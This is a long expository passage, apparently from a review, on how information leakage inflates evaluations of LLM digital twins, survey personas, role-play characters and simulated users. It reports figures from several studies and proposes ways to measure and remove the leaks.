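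On average, the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. Coverage was much higher for facts and behaviour (70%) than for political attitudes and votes (26%). On questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview twins still beat the demographic twins by 5 points, compared with 9 points across all questions.

Roughly 3 of the 9 points come from the uncovered questions, which make up 58.6% of the test (0.586 × 5 ≈ 3). The other 6 come from questions whose answers the transcript stated or, more often, implied. A twin is supposed to infer implied answers. If the interview twins got every stated answer right and the demographic twins got their usual 60%, the stated answers would account for about 4 of the 9 points.

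An older analysis of 59 participants, which measures accuracy as a fraction of the person's own retest consistency, shows a similar pattern. The interview twins led the demographic twins by 0.095 after the team removed the 30 questions that people were most likely to have answered outright in the interview, and by 0.080 after it removed another 30 that were easy to infer. Over all questions and participants, the lead was 0.11 or 0.12, depending on the model. In both analyses, the twins' lead shrinks by between 30% and 45% on the more distant questions but does not disappear.

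One weakness is that models did the labelling, and in the analysis of 200 people the same model also played the twins. If Opus 5.5 misses a hint when judging a transcript, it may still use that hint when answering as the person. In that case, some of the 5 points also come from hints in the transcript.

The same procedure found even more related questions in the survey data. A person's other answers stated the answer to only 5.5% of the questions, but stated or implied it for 54.8%. This makes it hard to know how accurate the survey twins, which scored 69.3%, would be on an unrelated topic.

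The personality results are more encouraging. Even with every item for a trait withheld, the survey twins' average error on the five-point trait scales was 0.49, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average for everyone and 0.30 for people's own retest. The twins therefore closed 46% of the gap between those two benchmarks, nearly as much as on the General Social Survey, where closely related questions were not withheld.

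The economic games gave the opposite result. No transcript stated how the person would play, and Opus 5.5 found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The interview twins' average error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone, and the demographic twins' was 0.27. One would expect this if twins need answers to similar questions to predict well. But Park and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's tendency to play for profit more consistently than people do, which could make the predictions inaccurate even with better data.

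### The held-out questions in Twin-2K-500

The Twin-2K-500 benchmark divides its questions more cleanly. Its 88 held-out questions belong to 17 tasks: 16 experiments on biased judgement and a pricing study that asks whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Toubia and colleagues withheld whole tasks, so a twin that predicts one purchase sees none of the person's answers about the other 39 products, and no obvious near-duplicates of the held-out questions appear in what it does see.

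The persona file still contains questions that are related to the test questions, though not the same. It includes household income, four questions about spending habits and a scale on owning few possessions, all of which bear on the pricing study. It also includes party, ideology and religious attendance, which bear on an experiment that asks for the person's views on ten political measures. Tests of numeracy and logical reasoning stay in the file, while puzzles about probability are in the test. A twin that did well on these test questions would have shown only that it can predict behaviour from a very thorough profile of related traits.

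It is not clear that the twins even did that. Their 71.72% accuracy beats random guessing, but the published comparison has no baseline that always predicts the most common answer. The twins all picked the safer lottery, and they also all chose the best strategy in a probability game, which only about 30% of the people did. Personal data contributed nothing to the twins' scores on tasks like these, because every twin gave the same answer.

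### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparisons in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They then compared people's answers with those of twins that had received different amounts of data, calculating accuracy as in Twin-2K-500.

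| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The empty persona achieves 88% of the full twin's improvement over random guessing. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record performed very similarly, so most of the detail made no measurable difference.

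The full twins do better when scored by correlation, which measures whether their predictions put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the full twins distinguish the two people. In the real data for that outcome, the correlation was 0.105 for demographic twins and 0.555 for full twins. The gain may have been so large because the full record contains questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which seem closely related to a feeling of lacking control, although the study did not sort its outcomes by how similar they were to questions in the record.

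The correlations in the two projects are not comparable because Peng and colleagues calculate them across people for each question, while Park and colleagues calculate them across questions for each person. The second method gives a twin a higher score if its answers reflect the fact that most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Park and colleagues' demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 for personality, but their average error was 0.65, exactly the same as if they had given everyone the sample average.

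Other survey answers added nine points to the demographic score in one project and almost nothing in the other. A plausible explanation is that the first project's questions were more similar to ones the twins had already seen answered. Those twins filled gaps in a survey from the rest of the same survey, while the second project's twins answered new studies by 23 researchers with different interests. The newer model is unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-4o twins also gained almost nine points from the survey answers. But one project counted exact matches on attitudes and the other measured distances, often in experiments, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of question similarity.

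### Past answers in a Dutch panel

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, more directly varied how similar the questions in the prompt were to the ones being predicted. They used the LISS panel, in which Dutch households answer surveys year after year. Some of its questionnaires recur, so a person's answer to the same question from an earlier year could easily end up in the prompt. To avoid this, the team split the data by date and type. Twins predicting answers to the recurring questionnaires in 2023 received only answers from one-off studies before that year.

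The team then gave GPT-5.4 increasing amounts of information about 500 people. It matched 47.8% of their answers with no information, 50.7% with 34 background facts such as age and income, and 52.1% with a written profile based on past answers. Also adding the past answers that software found closest in meaning to the test questions brought the score to 53.1%.

The closest past answers therefore added one point, and between 0.6 and 1.3 points for the other two models. This small effect understates the value of related answers, because the profile already summarised the same answers and the lookup could add only what the profile had left out. Because the split was strict, even the closest past answer may also not have been very similar. Personal information as a whole added 5.3 points, measured against the model's own default rather than the most common human answer. Jia and colleagues found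 that the twins did best on questions with little variation and on people with common patterns of answers, which is also where a baseline that gives the most common answer does best.

### Missing information or different reasoning?

A twin may get a distant question wrong because the person's data lacked the necessary information, or because the model had the information but used it differently than the person would. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tried to distinguish these causes. They interviewed homeowners about windows and doors for about half an hour, then showed them two mailers, two commercials and two sets of marketing claims, none of which had come up in the interviews. Both the participants and their twins rated or ranked the material and explained their reactions.

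A model judge then gave each response two ratings from 0 to 4. "Training data relevance" is how far the person's own reasons can be traced to something they said in the interview, which the judge rated without seeing the twin's answer. "Reasoning fidelity" is how closely the twin's explanation resembles the person's. Suppose a man dislikes a commercial because he distrusts financing offers. If he complained about financing in the interview, relevance is high. If his twin ignores the complaint and objects to the music, fidelity is low even though the interview contained the relevant information.

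Among the 139 people an AI had interviewed, each extra point of relevance was associated with 2.9 points more accuracy on the ratings, and each extra point of fidelity with 8.5 points more. Missing information is evidently part of the problem, and Deng and colleagues conclude that twins also reason differently from people. The fidelity result is harder to interpret, because a twin that happens to give the right rating will usually offer reasons that suit it, and these will tend to resemble the person's reasons. Similar reasoning may therefore partly result from accuracy rather than cause it.

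The team also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on these ratings. They gave each twin the person's reaction to one commercial and asked it to predict the reaction to the other, and did the same with the mailers. Demographics alone had given an accuracy of 0.731, and the interview and several personality scales together had raised it by 1.2 points to 0.743. Adding a single closely related task raised it by another 4.4 points to 0.787. The related rating probably shows whether someone is a generous or a harsh judge of advertising. It was much less useful for ranking marketing claims, where the improvement was not significant.

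### Fair inference or inflation?

Deng and colleagues suspect that part of the gain in the original interview study comes from leakage, because the interviews cover many of the same topics as the tests, such as politics, values and family. Peng and colleagues objected that nobody could judge the results without knowing how much the test questions differed from the transcripts. The revised study addresses much of this objection by listing the 27 dropped questions and estimating how many answers the transcripts contained, but the transcripts remain private.

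The defence of keeping related answers is that people's attitudes are related, and a good twin should make use of that. A company that knows what its customers thought of last year's phone will ask about this year's phone, not an unrelated topic. Removing every related answer would test the twin on a task that nobody wants it to do. Park and colleagues limit their recommendation of rich interviews to cases where future questions fall in the same domain, and say that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost for a task about exercise.

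This defence works for the claim that twins can answer further questions on topics the person has already discussed, but not for the broader claim that a twin can stand in for someone on any subject. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier revision of the same study with the phrase "general-purpose simulation of individuals" in its title. If that is the claim, the related answers inflate the measured accuracy. The economic games and the 19 new studies test this claim better, and in them the personal data added little or nothing to accuracy.

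Near-duplicate test questions are hard to justify under either claim. If a person has already answered practically the same question, a program that copies the old answer will do as well as a twin, so accuracy on these questions can't show that a twin is worth building.

For everything else, evaluators could report the twin's score, the common-answer baseline and the retest ceiling separately for near and distant questions. Readers could then estimate the twin's accuracy on their own mix of questions. In the invented example, a company whose questions include only 5% near-duplicates should expect 0.05 × 96 + 0.95 × 60, or about 62%, instead of the advertised 69%.

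## What do a famous name and the model's own knowledge add to the score?

An evaluator can find a near-duplicate question by reading the prompt. Stored knowledge is harder to catch, because a few words in the prompt, such as the name of a character or product, can trigger it. An overlap audit won't flag these words, since they don't contain anyone's answer.

Suppose a profile describes a vain, well-born schoolboy who resents a more celebrated classmate, and the model has to write his reaction to losing a match. Without a name, the model has only that description to work from. If the profile adds that the boy is Draco Malfoy, the model can also use what it learned from seven Harry Potter novels and a huge amount of fan writing, including his favourite insults and how he behaved after earlier defeats. The model learned in training which words tend to follow which, and passages about Malfoy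 share a lot of wording, so his name makes his usual turns of phrase more likely.

A survey question can have the same effect. A man who has never heard of psyllium husk can only guess whether he would take it, but the model playing him has probably read that it is a fibre supplement. The evaluator supplied neither fact, whereas *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) examines secrets written into the prompt.

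### Hiding the character's name

To measure how much a character's name adds to the score, Peng and Chen replaced it throughout the prompt with a marker meaning "anonymous character". For example, a line about Harry Potter's friends Ron and Hermione became a line about the anonymous character's friends Ron and Hermione. They put the real name back in the model's reply before scoring it. Otherwise the scorer might have marked the reply down just for containing a placeholder, and the lower score would have looked like an effect of removing the name from the prompt.

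They used two benchmarks. CharacterEval, which has a trained scoring model, contains 8,032 questions in Chinese for 77 characters. Five of the 12 qualities it grades make up "character consistency" (three about knowledge of the role and two about behaviour and speech). RoleAgentBench covers 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. For this benchmark, GPT-4o mini compared the named and masked replies twice, with the order swapped, and a reply won only if it came out ahead both times.

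The table gives the consistency averages from CharacterEval. The last column is the leakage through the name, if the claim excludes the model's own knowledge of the character.

| Model | Name shown | Name masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | −0.006 |

The effects are small. GPT-4o's score fell by about 2% of the scale's range, and only its drop was statistically significant. Llama's score didn't fall. The direction is more consistent across all 12 qualities. The masked version scored lower in 31 of 36 comparisons, but only five of those drops were significant, all of them GPT-4o's. On RoleAgentBench, the named replies also won more often than the masked ones. GPT-4o mini was instructed to prefer replies with richer knowledge of the role, so this benchmark rewards the knowledge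 that a famous name supplies.

The name seems to have made GPT-4o act the part more vividly, and there is less sign that it made the model better informed. When the name was removed, the score for behaviour fell by 0.23, which accounts for half of the drop in the average. The three knowledge scores fell by about 0.05 each, which was not significant. They should have fallen the most if the name had mainly given GPT-4o facts about the character.

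Peng and Chen also had each model take a 60-item personality test in character, then added the resulting four-letter personality type to the masked prompt, with definitions of the categories. Across the 43 characters in this experiment, GPT-4o's average consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.975, a gain nearly twice as large as the loss from hiding the name. Most of the gain was again in behaviour. The label came from the model's own test answers, so it can't have told the model anything new about the character. Peng and Chen take the drop after masking as a sign that models rely on their memory of characters. That may be right, but a general nudge towards more expressive acting could explain a good part of GPT-4o's result. The other two models hardly responded to either the label or the name.

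The masking was also incomplete because it left in companions' names. In one published example, Professor McGonagall asks Malfoy about a flying lesson and mentions both Potter and Gryffindor. The model playing Malfoy, whose name is masked, answers with contempt for Longbottom and calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". A model with knowledge of the books can probably identify its character from such clues without the name. Peng and Chen acknowledge this, and list nicknames and well-known traits as further clues.

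So the 0.092 measures the effect of the name alone, with the other clues still in place, and the full contribution of stored knowledge could be larger. Llama's result could mean either that it did not use its stored knowledge of the characters or that it identified them from the remaining clues. An evaluator could test this by prompting the model to name each masked character, then reporting the score separately for the characters it failed to identify.

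All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models probably know more about minor characters, but they are also better at following a long profile, so a name could now add more or less to the score than it did for these three.

### Famous characters against invented ones

Researchers can avoid the problem of incomplete masking by using characters that no model has ever read about. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animated series with 102 invented ones in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (titled *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* in its first version, from January 2026).

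The comparison needs profiles of similar quality, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the famous and invented characters using the same 28-field template, which covers things like speech, morality and conduct in close relationships. It worked from fan encyclopedia pages for the famous characters and from stories another model had written about randomly generated people for the invented ones. The famous profiles were slightly longer, at 622 words against 551.

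Five models then played the characters in two settings, with GPT-4o as the judge. In single-turn interviews, graded from 1 to 5, the famous characters scored at most 0.07 higher. The difference was significant for two models and close to zero for two others. In the longer setting, three characters from the same work acted out a scene for 18 turns. With every model, the invented characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher, on scores that ranged from about 20 to 43. Only the largest difference, for DeepSeek-V3.2, was significant.

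Any advantage fame gives in an interview therefore disappears in a longer scene, and may even reverse. Jun and colleagues suggest that what the model remembers about a character starts to compete with the profile and the events of the scene. In the first version of the study, they examined attention patterns in Qwen3-8B and found that the profile took effect at a later stage of processing for famous characters than for invented ones. This fits their explanation, but it is weak support because it comes from attention patterns in one small model.

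This design compares different characters, whereas the open-minus-closed subtraction compares the same character with and without a name. Famous characters may be harder to play convincingly. GPT-4o was also trained on text about them, so it may detect when a line sounds wrong for them, whereas it can check an invented woman's lines only against her profile.

Jun and colleagues partly dealt with this by swapping only the personal attributes section between famous and invented profiles. If the scores depended on fame, the invented characters should have gained from the swap. In interviews both groups lost between 0.11 and 0.18 points, which looks more like the effect of a profile whose parts don't fit together. Being immoral lowered a character's score far more than being unknown did. Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points below moral ones in the interviews and 6 to 9 points below them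 in the scenes.

The two studies largely agree that fame adds little to the score. But Jun and colleagues limit their result to rich profiles, and theirs contained about 150 separate facts each. A model told only "You are Sherlock Holmes" must get everything else from training, while the same model told "You are Thomas Aldridge, a detective" has almost nothing to work with. Neither study tested prompts this short, where a name is likely to matter most.

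### Rating things the persona has never heard of

Survey personas are usually anonymous, so the question is more likely than the persona's name to draw out the model's stored knowledge. Leakage of this kind is also harder to detect. If a medieval monk explains how a microwave oven works, anyone can see the mistake, but if a persona rates an obscure supplement 4 out of 7, there is no correct answer to check the rating against. Asking the persona whether it knows the supplement isn't a reliable check either, because the answer comes from the same model that may be leaking knowledge.

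Lee and colleagues got around this by pairing each real item with a fabricated twin, a made-up name that looks like the real one but refers to nothing. (These twins are survey items and have nothing to do with digital twins of people.) The twin of psyllium husk was "psyllyer humb". A persona that really knows nothing should treat the two names much alike, so the measure is

contrast = rating of the real item − rating of its fabricated twin.

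The real items were obscure but verifiable terms from six domains: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Before collecting any ratings, the team used reference sources to mark each item's record as favourable or unfavourable, and left out items with mixed records.

They then made 1,158 candidate twins with a language model from a different family and a program that recombines pieces of words. They threw out the 697 candidates that any model in the study claimed to recognise, and from the remaining 461 they chose 178, one for each real item. Of the real items, 88 were favourable and 90 unfavourable.

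Each domain had three personas whose jobs, education and interests gave them little reason to know the items, plus an expert and a version with no persona. The team established in three ways that a persona didn't know a particular item:

- They asked the persona whether it knew the item, then had it rate the item, and kept only the ratings that followed a "no".
- They asked for the rating first and the question about knowledge second, and again kept only the "no" cases.
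- They wrote into the prompt that this person has never heard of this item.

Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families produced 145,560 ratings in all, on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a separate check with 24 real items, the team told personas that they had never heard of an item and then asked whether they knew it. Each of two models was asked 96 such questions, and no persona said yes. Telling the personas this seems to have been necessary, because low-knowledge personas that weren't told claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable items and 4.9% of the unfavourable ones.

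The personas followed the instructions less well in their ratings. With the same sentence in the prompt, they rated favourable real items an average of 0.324 points above their twins (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was 0.391 when the question about knowledge came first and 0.467 when it came second. All five models showed the effect, with differences from 0.188 to 0.407, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins, so a few odd items can't explain it.

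The expert personas' ratings help show whether a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 points is large. When the rating came first, low-knowledge personas gave the fabricated twins of favourable items an average of 3.37 and the real items 3.89, while experts gave the real items 5.51. The low-knowledge personas' average for real items was therefore about a quarter of the way from their average for fabricated items to the experts' average for real ones. This slightly overstates the leak, because the averages include cases in which a persona said it knew the item.

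### Why the unfavourable items seemed to show nothing

For items with a bad record, the average contrast was only 0.077 and not distinguishable from zero. However, the results by domain, all with the "never heard of it" sentence in the prompt, suggest that models leak unfavourable knowledge as well as favourable.

| Domain | Favourable items | Unfavourable items |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
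| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 |

For household chemicals, the survey asked how safe the substance was to use around the home. Personas rated chemicals with a good record 0.285 points safer than their twins, and chemicals with a bad record 0.565 points less safe. If they had only been responding to a vague sense that the real names were familiar, both groups should have moved in the same direction. Lee and colleagues split the two numbers into a part that all real items share and a part that follows the documented facts:

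shared part = (0.285 + (−0.565)) ÷ 2 = −0.140

factual part = (0.285 − (−0.565)) ÷ 2 = 0.425

The factual part is three times as large. A persona who has "never heard of" a hazardous chemical still rates it more dangerous than a made-up name.

For brands, the survey asked how likely the person was to buy from the company. The shared part is 0.568 and the factual part is −0.063. Real companies with a bad record outscored their invented counterparts by more than real companies with a good record did, which suggests that ratings depended mainly on whether the company existed. The calculation assumes that familiarity helps good and bad items equally, and that good and bad facts shift ratings by the same amount in opposite directions. Neither assumption is certain, but the opposite signs in the table don't depend on the calculation.

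The overall average hides all this because the domains cancel out. Household chemicals and food additives, where the question asks fairly directly about the documented hazard, had 32 unfavourable items with an average contrast of −0.359. Brands and civic organisations also had 32, with an average of +0.438. The other 26 averaged about +0.17, so

(32 × −0.359 + 32 × 0.438 + 26 × 0.17) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.08.

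Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing that the average was near zero, so it is a hypothesis for the next study to test. The domains differ in both their items and their questions, and either difference could cause the reversal. In any case, evaluators who check for this leak should do so separately for each type of question.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that knowledge with only an indirect bearing on an answer can also cause trouble. They told models to behave as if everything after a certain date were unknown. GPT-4o did this on 65% of questions directly about later events, but on only 51% of those where a later event affected the outcome. Asking it to think step by step cut the second figure to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the forbidden events. Having it first restate the cutoff in one short sentence raised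 the figure to 65%.

### Does this knowledge raise the fidelity score?

The weakest point of the study by Lee and colleagues is the match between real items and their fake-named twins. One of the team's checks found that the real and fake names differed more in their number of word fragments than intended. The names also carried hints about quality. Without any persona, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins refers to anything. A person who knows neither name might also prefer the sound of psyllium husk to psyllyer humb. Part of the 0.324 could come from such guesses, which the design can't separate from knowledge of the item.

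The study also had no human participants, so it is unclear how people who truly don't know an item would rate it. The results show that the personas didn't behave as instructed, but not whether their answers became more or less like those of real people.

If real people without this knowledge treat the two names alike, the extra 0.324 points is an error. Under the accuracy formula used for Twin-2K-500, it would lower accuracy by up to 0.324 ÷ 6, or about 0.05. But if the persona description is wrong and the real respondent does know the item, the leak moves the persona's rating closer to that person's answer and raises the score for a reason unrelated to the description.

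Even a leak that lowers fidelity can do damage in practice. A company might test its new brand name against that of an established but obscure competitor, using synthetic customers who are supposed to know neither. The figures for brands suggest that the competitor would start about half a point ahead.

### Characters who know their own future

The evidence that forbidden knowledge can raise a score is clearer in role-play. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, each fixed at a particular moment in the story. For example, Harry Potter in his first year at school should be puzzled by a question about his wife. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mention anything from the character's future, GPT-4o correctly answered only 46% of the questions about future events, compared with 90% of those about past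 events that the character had witnessed.

The model could work out when the events happened. In another version, Ahn and colleagues first had it identify where the scene belonged in the series, then added a warning to the prompt if the scene lay in the character's future. This raised the result on future events to 94.5%, but the personality rating, which GPT-4 Turbo gave on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 6.26 to 6.02. Ahn and colleagues say the judge appeared to give higher ratings to characters who revealed future events, since an honest "I don't know what you mean" shows less personality. An evaluator who reported only that rating would have ranked the version without the warning higher, even though it leaked more.

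More recent models still have the problem. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 40 real and fictional characters. They asked whether each character knew of something outside their time or world, and in a separate run they asked a factual question about it, with a refusal as one of five options. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing of it 86.9% of the time but chose the refusal only 45.2% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0% and 64.4%. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between what personas claim to know and how they rate things.

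Han and colleagues also checked that the models weren't just guessing. They looked at cases where GPT-5.5 denied knowing a person or character from another world, then answered a factual question about them correctly. In 98.3% of these cases, it also answered a related question correctly when playing that person or character. The multiple-choice format may make the problem look worse than it is, because four of the five options are answers to the question and models have had a lot of practice at picking the right one.

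A low refusal rate can also come from guessing rather than stored knowledge. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini multiple-choice questions about eight novels, giving it only a character profile. It refused only 38.2% of the questions the character couldn't have answered, but it also correctly answered only 36.4% of those the character could have answered. It evidently didn't remember the books in much detail, so many of the answers it should have withheld may have been guesses.

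Characters also change in ways that a test of facts doesn't capture. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the same situation to a character at several stages of a novel. For example, when a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, Harry should refuse early in the series and agree later, so his name alone doesn't determine the right answer. For all six models tested, the best addition to the prompt was an account of how the character had developed up to that chapter, which beat every other kind of context by at least 2.2 points on a 100-point scale.

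### When the famous character is the product

A company that sells a Harry Potter chatbot, however, wants its model to know the books, and its customers would be disappointed by a Harry who knew only what was in a short profile. In that case, what the model learned about him in training is permitted information, and hiding his name would test something different from the product being sold.

The reply is right, but it supports only a claim about that character, or at most about characters as well known as he is. Peng and Chen wanted scores that would carry over to people the model has never read about, such as private individuals, and for this purpose the name is a leak. The results of Jun and colleagues suggest that scores for famous characters carry over reasonably well to invented ones if both have detailed profiles, but the same may not be true for a customer described in two lines.

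An evaluator may also permit the model to use only part of what it knows. One reason Ahn and colleagues give for fixing characters in time is that some users will be waiting for a new television version of a story and don't want spoilers. For them, a first-year Harry should know everything in the books up to that point and nothing after it, so the evaluator has to name the chapter where the permitted information ends.

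## What if the simulated person is shown what a real person could not see?

Simulated conversations often depend on private information, such as a simulated buyer's top price or the film a simulated film fan is looking for, and the evaluator has to write this information into a prompt. This does no harm as long as only the character who is supposed to have the information can use it.

Giving a simulated person information that a real person could not see can inflate two different scores. When one model plays both buyer and seller, the simulated people may seem more socially skilled than they are. A simulated user who is used to test another product, such as a film recommender, may give away the answer and make the recommender look better than it is.

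### One writer for both characters

The $100 chair sale comes from a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who argue that earlier simulations had largely overlooked which character knows what. The experiment used 90 scenarios, including a road trip on which neither friend wants to drive, and gave each of the two characters a private goal. Five pairs of characters played every scenario, for 450 simulations per model in each setting. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 rated, from 0 to 10, how well the characters achieved their goals.

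There were three settings:

- **Separate agents.** Two copies of the model took turns, and neither could see the other character's goal.
- **Mind readers.** Two copies took turns in the same way, but each prompt also contained the other character's goal and secrets.
- **Single writer.** One copy received all the information and wrote the whole conversation in one go, like a scriptwriter.

| Model | Separate agents | Mind readers | Single writer |
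|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Here, it is the simulated people whose score is inflated. The single writer knows both characters' secrets and also decides what both of them do, so either could explain its high score. The mind readers know the same secrets but control only one character each, so the gap between them and the separate agents is the effect of seeing the other character's secret. The rest of the single writer's lead over the separate agents comes from having one writer control both characters. Seeing the secrets accounts for 0.50 of the 1.49 points for GPT-3.5, about a third, and 0.81 of the 0.91 points for Mixtral, nearly 90%. The pattern was much the same when the characters had names but no biographies.

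The split also depends on the task. In one cooperative scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The mind readers did about as well as the single writer, and both did significantly better than the separate agents. This makes sense, since the only real obstacle is not knowing who the other person's friends are. In a published example, each man has five friends, and Jacob is the only one they share. After a little small talk, the single writer has one of them ask, "do you know Jacob?" Someone who was guessing would name Jacob first one time in five. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the single writer's conversations and 39% of the way through the separate agents' conversations.

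In bargaining, the mind readers did significantly worse than the single writer, so information explains only part of the gap. A buyer who can see the seller's lowest price knows whether a deal is possible, but still can't make the seller agree to it. The single writer writes both sides, so it can make them agree. Its conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate agents.

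Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer and had it play separate agents again. It now made a deal 93% of the time, although neither side could see the other's goal. The training had probably taught it to be agreeable rather than to negotiate well.

No people played these scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether 30% or 94% is closer to how often real buyers and sellers agree. Some of the separate agents' failures may reflect weak models, and both models are now very old, so the size of the gap could be quite different today. Reading the conversations wouldn't have exposed the leak. Human raters found the single writer's dialogues more natural, probably in part because the separate agents were so wordy.

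Published studies don't always state which setting they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of the well-known 2023 "generative agents" simulation to learn that an early version had used a single writer. They propose that every simulation come with a short card that states, among other things, whether the characters have different information.

### A simulated user who names the film

A conversational recommender asks what someone feels like watching and suggests films. To test one cheaply, researchers have a model play a user with a particular film in mind. The usual score is recall, the share of conversations in which that film is among the recommender's top suggestions. "Recall@50" is computed over the top 50 suggestions, and "recall@1" over only the first.

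*How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) examines iEvaLM, a user simulator that receives the title of the target film and the beginning of a conversation between two people. It then continues that conversation with the recommender for up to five turns. Sometimes the title was already in the human conversation, and sometimes the simulated user said it. In both cases the recommender only had to repeat the title, so the leak inflated the recommender's score.

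The team tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and three purpose-built recommenders on two collections of film conversations. They then left out the successful conversations in which the title had leaked and calculated recall again. These are the results for the collection called OpenDialKG:

| Recommender | Recall@1, all | Recall@1, leaks removed | Fall | Recall@50, all | Recall@50, leaks removed | Fall |
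|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.269 | 0.086 | 68.0% | 0.603 | 0.367 | 39.1% |
| BARCOR | 0.273 | 0.198 | 27.5% | 0.540 | 0.369 | 31.7% |
| UniCRS | 0.280 | 0.167 | 40.4% | 0.646 | 0.461 | 28.6% |
| ChatGPT | 0.425 | 0.127 | 70.1% | 0.941 | 0.912 | 3.1% |

ChatGPT's 3.1% understates how much it benefited from the leaks, because 50 suggestions are so many. With one suggestion, its recall fell by 70.1%, the most of the four. On the other collection, ReDial, its recall fell by 21.4% with 50 suggestions and by 80.0% with one.

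The leaks also affected which recommender looked better. On OpenDialKG, when both made 50 suggestions, KBRD's recall was 0.063 higher than BARCOR's with the leaks but nearly the same without them. When both made one suggestion, they were level with the leaks, but BARCOR's recall was more than twice KBRD's without them.

These falls probably overstate the effect of the leakage, because the recommender might have found some of the films anyway. Suppose a recommender ignores everything the user says about titles and finds the target in half of 100 conversations. If the title leaked in 40 of them, about 20 of those would be successes anyway. Leaving out these 20 successes gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, so recall appears to fall by a quarter although the leak had no effect. A few of the published figures also rise slightly after the removal. Leaving out successes can't cause that, so small differences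 probably don't mean much.

It is better to remove the leak and run the test again. Zhu and colleagues built a second simulator, SimpleUserSim, which receives the target film's attributes but doesn't learn its title until the recommender has suggested it. On ReDial, UniCRS's recall@1 dropped from 0.219 to 0.073, while ChatGPT's dropped only from 0.220 to 0.209. UniCRS had apparently relied on the simulator giving the title, but a description was usually enough for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's recall fell by 5% in this test, compared with 32% when conversations in which the first simulator had said the title were left out. However, SimpleUserSim also has separate prompts for small talk, answering questions and reacting to suggestions. These may improve its descriptions, which would hide some of the effect of removing the title.

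The simulated user sometimes named the target title even when its prompt didn't include it. For example, when it listed a favourite director's best films, it could include the target from the model's stored knowledge. Excluding these conversations lowered ChatGPT's recall@1 by another 4.8% on ReDial and 8.9% on OpenDialKG.

Replacing the simulator also doesn't remove titles from the human part of the conversation. A very high share of the successes came on the recommender's first turn, before the simulated user had said anything, so many of these tests measured how well the recommender used an old conversation and had little to do with the simulated user. An evaluator could cut off the old conversation before the title appears, or choose a target that nobody in it has mentioned.

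### Describing someone's taste without naming films

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) addresses a leak that mainly inflates the simulated user's own score. Each simulated user is based on a real person's Amazon reviews of films and television. If the prompt lists the films that person reviewed, the model can seem to imitate the person's taste accurately just by repeating the titles.

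They replace the list with a summary. Software selects up to five titles from the person's history, and Llama 3.3 70B describes the person's taste without naming any films. For example, *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* become "prefers character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity".

A summary vague enough to hide the films may also leave out what is distinctive about the person's taste. The one about crime dramas would suit both someone who loved *Goodfellas* and someone who found it unwatchable but loved *The Godfather*. Five titles may also miss a whole side of a person's taste, such as the cartoons they watch with their children. Adding detail makes the summary describe the person better but also makes the original films easier to infer. A model may well infer *The Godfather* even from the vague version, because it is so famous.

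An evaluator could check for this by giving a separate model only the summary and asking it to guess films the person liked. The films to be guessed should include some of the five used to write the summary and some equally popular ones from the rest of the person's history. If the model guesses both groups about equally well, the summary probably describes the person's taste. If it does much better on the films used for the summary, the summary still reveals the titles.

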